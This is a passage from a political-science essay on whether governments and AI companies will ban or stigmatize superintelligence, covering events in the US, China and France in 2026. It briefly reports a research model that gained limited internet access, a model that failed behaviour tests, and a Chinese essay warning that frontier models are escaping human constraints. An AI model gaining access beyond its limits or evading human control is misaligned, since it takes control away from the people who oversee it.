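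The main objection in Washington is that a ban would let China pull ahead. Sanders replies that the two countries would have to cooperate, and he cites the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. That treaty did not stigmatize the missiles it banned, so it is a better precedent for a deal than for a taboo.

The argument over a ban has spread beyond Congress. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has promoted a call for a treaty. Miotti (2026), in Time's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot." Two weeks earlier, Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) had recommended regulation and better security instead of a ban. On the same day, the Bangor Daily News' *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026) rejected the idea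 that there was a race to win.

Opponents of superintelligence cannot count on scientists to agree that it is dangerous, as they agreed that gas choked people and that atomic bombs destroyed cities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the danger. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded." A politician who doesn't want a ban can cite LeCun.

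### Companies that ask for brakes

Realists did not predict how strongly the companies would call for a slowdown. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On 12 September Amodei went further and said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a statement in which about 1,337 employees of the main Western laboratories asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. On the day Sanders introduced his bill, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

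David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they set the pace themselves. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that the companies could hold safety talks. An agreement of the kind Sacks recommended might therefore break the law.

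The companies want a slowdown that binds their competitors too, because a firm that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to the others and its investors would object. The executives' position resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. Executives can take this position without thinking that building superintelligence is wrong. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, spoke more like a moral objector. He described the industry as building a mind "without understanding what it wants," but he asked for a mutual slowdown with China and did not reject the goal of building superintelligence outright.

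OpenAI did stop some work on its own. Axios reported on 18 August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

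The reasons OpenAI gave for its late-September decisions all concerned safety failures it expected to fix. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and reviews each one before staff may use it. It admitted that the stricter rules were slowing its releases. Training had resumed by then, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month. OpenAI's restraint near the frontier counts somewhat against the realist prediction, but it lasted days or weeks and involved no stigma.

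### The White House embraces the word

President Trump answered Amodei the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. Superville and Tang quote him as blaming "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen," but also saying "we can put guardrails." He wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away," but not if they meant losing the country's edge over China. A week later, Trump assured Americans that robots would not be attacking them any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026).

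On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to prefer "Super Intelligence," or "SI," to "artificial intelligence" in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "Era of Super Intelligence." Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's judgement that this was an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development."

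If Politico is right, Trump was fighting the stigma directly. Adler-Nissen uses the term counter-stigmatization for when a condemned state turns its stigma into a source of pride. Eisenhower and Dulles also wanted to destroy a taboo, but they complained about it in private. Trump took the word campaigners use for the technology they want to prohibit and put it on government letterhead. He may also just like superlatives. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, notes that he has called AI "superior intelligence" too, and worries that this language presents the president as the indispensable guardian of something above ordinary human control.

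Whatever the motive, the order makes it harder to distinguish superintelligence from other AI. If the government calls every AI system "super intelligence," a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban all AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. A broad definition would suit the president's purposes better than those of the people campaigning for a ban.

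The administration has made only voluntary concessions. In June, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and credited American leadership partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

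The accord followed a meeting at the White House. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who attended. The leaders of six companies signed, and Deadline reported that their promise to regulate themselves was described as "morally binding". A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation, so the accord depends on shame. The signatories promised to address concerns about AI, but they did not promise to refrain from building superintelligence.

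The government has given mixed signals about China. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that month and then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The next day, Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to propose a joint system for warning of AI incidents. Such a system would help two racing countries avoid accidents and misunderstandings without requiring either to slow down. Bessent also said that AI laboratories must own their risks. Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (2026) reports that by early November Trump was praising the "riches" that AI brings. Grassroots opposition was growing at the same time.

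### A warning from Beijing and a call from Paris

Official language has changed more in China than in the United States. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

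A constructivist could take the essay as an early sign of a norm. A realist would point out that China is behind the United States and would gain from an American slowdown, as Britain hoped to gain from a ban on aerial bombing in 1907. A government can also publish a warning like the essay's and keep building. The Soviet Union campaigned for nuclear disarmament in 1946 while developing its own bomb.

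Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but China and the United States did not. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading powers therefore declined to join even an agreement that would have constrained them very little. The split among companies is harder for realists to explain, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed while Google and Meta, which compete with them in AI, did not.

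Leaders of other countries have said more. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute in September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations to rein in the race but said the situation required practical solutions. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year.

### Which prediction fits

Governments' actions so far fit the realist prediction. No government near the frontier has banned building superintelligence, and the president of the leading country has said openly that he wants to win the race. Realists did worse at predicting who would object. Some of the loudest warnings have come from executives and engineers inside the laboratories, who have more to lose from a ban than anyone else. But they mostly ask for a slower race, and their companies have meanwhile kept training and releasing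 models.

Constructivists can point to how much officials have explained themselves. Trump, Johnson and Bessent all answered the critics, and none of them said that victory would justify losing control of AI. They concede that AI should stay under human control. That norm forbids recklessness but allows them to build superintelligence if they think they can control it. Nobody in the administration has described superintelligence the way Iraq described gas, as wrong in general but excused by special circumstances.

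The timing also weakens the case that the Statement changed how leaders talk. Most of the official explanations came eleven months after it, within days of Amodei's appeal and during an election campaign in which voters were angry about data centres. Officials might have given the same answers to executives and voters without the Statement.

It is too early to tell whether anyone is holding back from superintelligence itself. As far as is publicly known, no company can build it yet, so its absence is not evidence of restraint, let alone of stigma. Restraint will be tested when a company or government believes that it can build superintelligence and that its rivals are close behind. OpenAI's pauses are only weak evidence of what would happen then, because the company could expect to make up the lost weeks.

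Outsiders also cannot hear what officials say in private about superintelligence, and private remarks were Tannenwald's best evidence about the bomb. Dulles's admission that world opinion ruled out using the bomb stayed secret for decades. If an American or Chinese official has made a similar admission about superintelligence, the public may not learn of it until long after the race is over.
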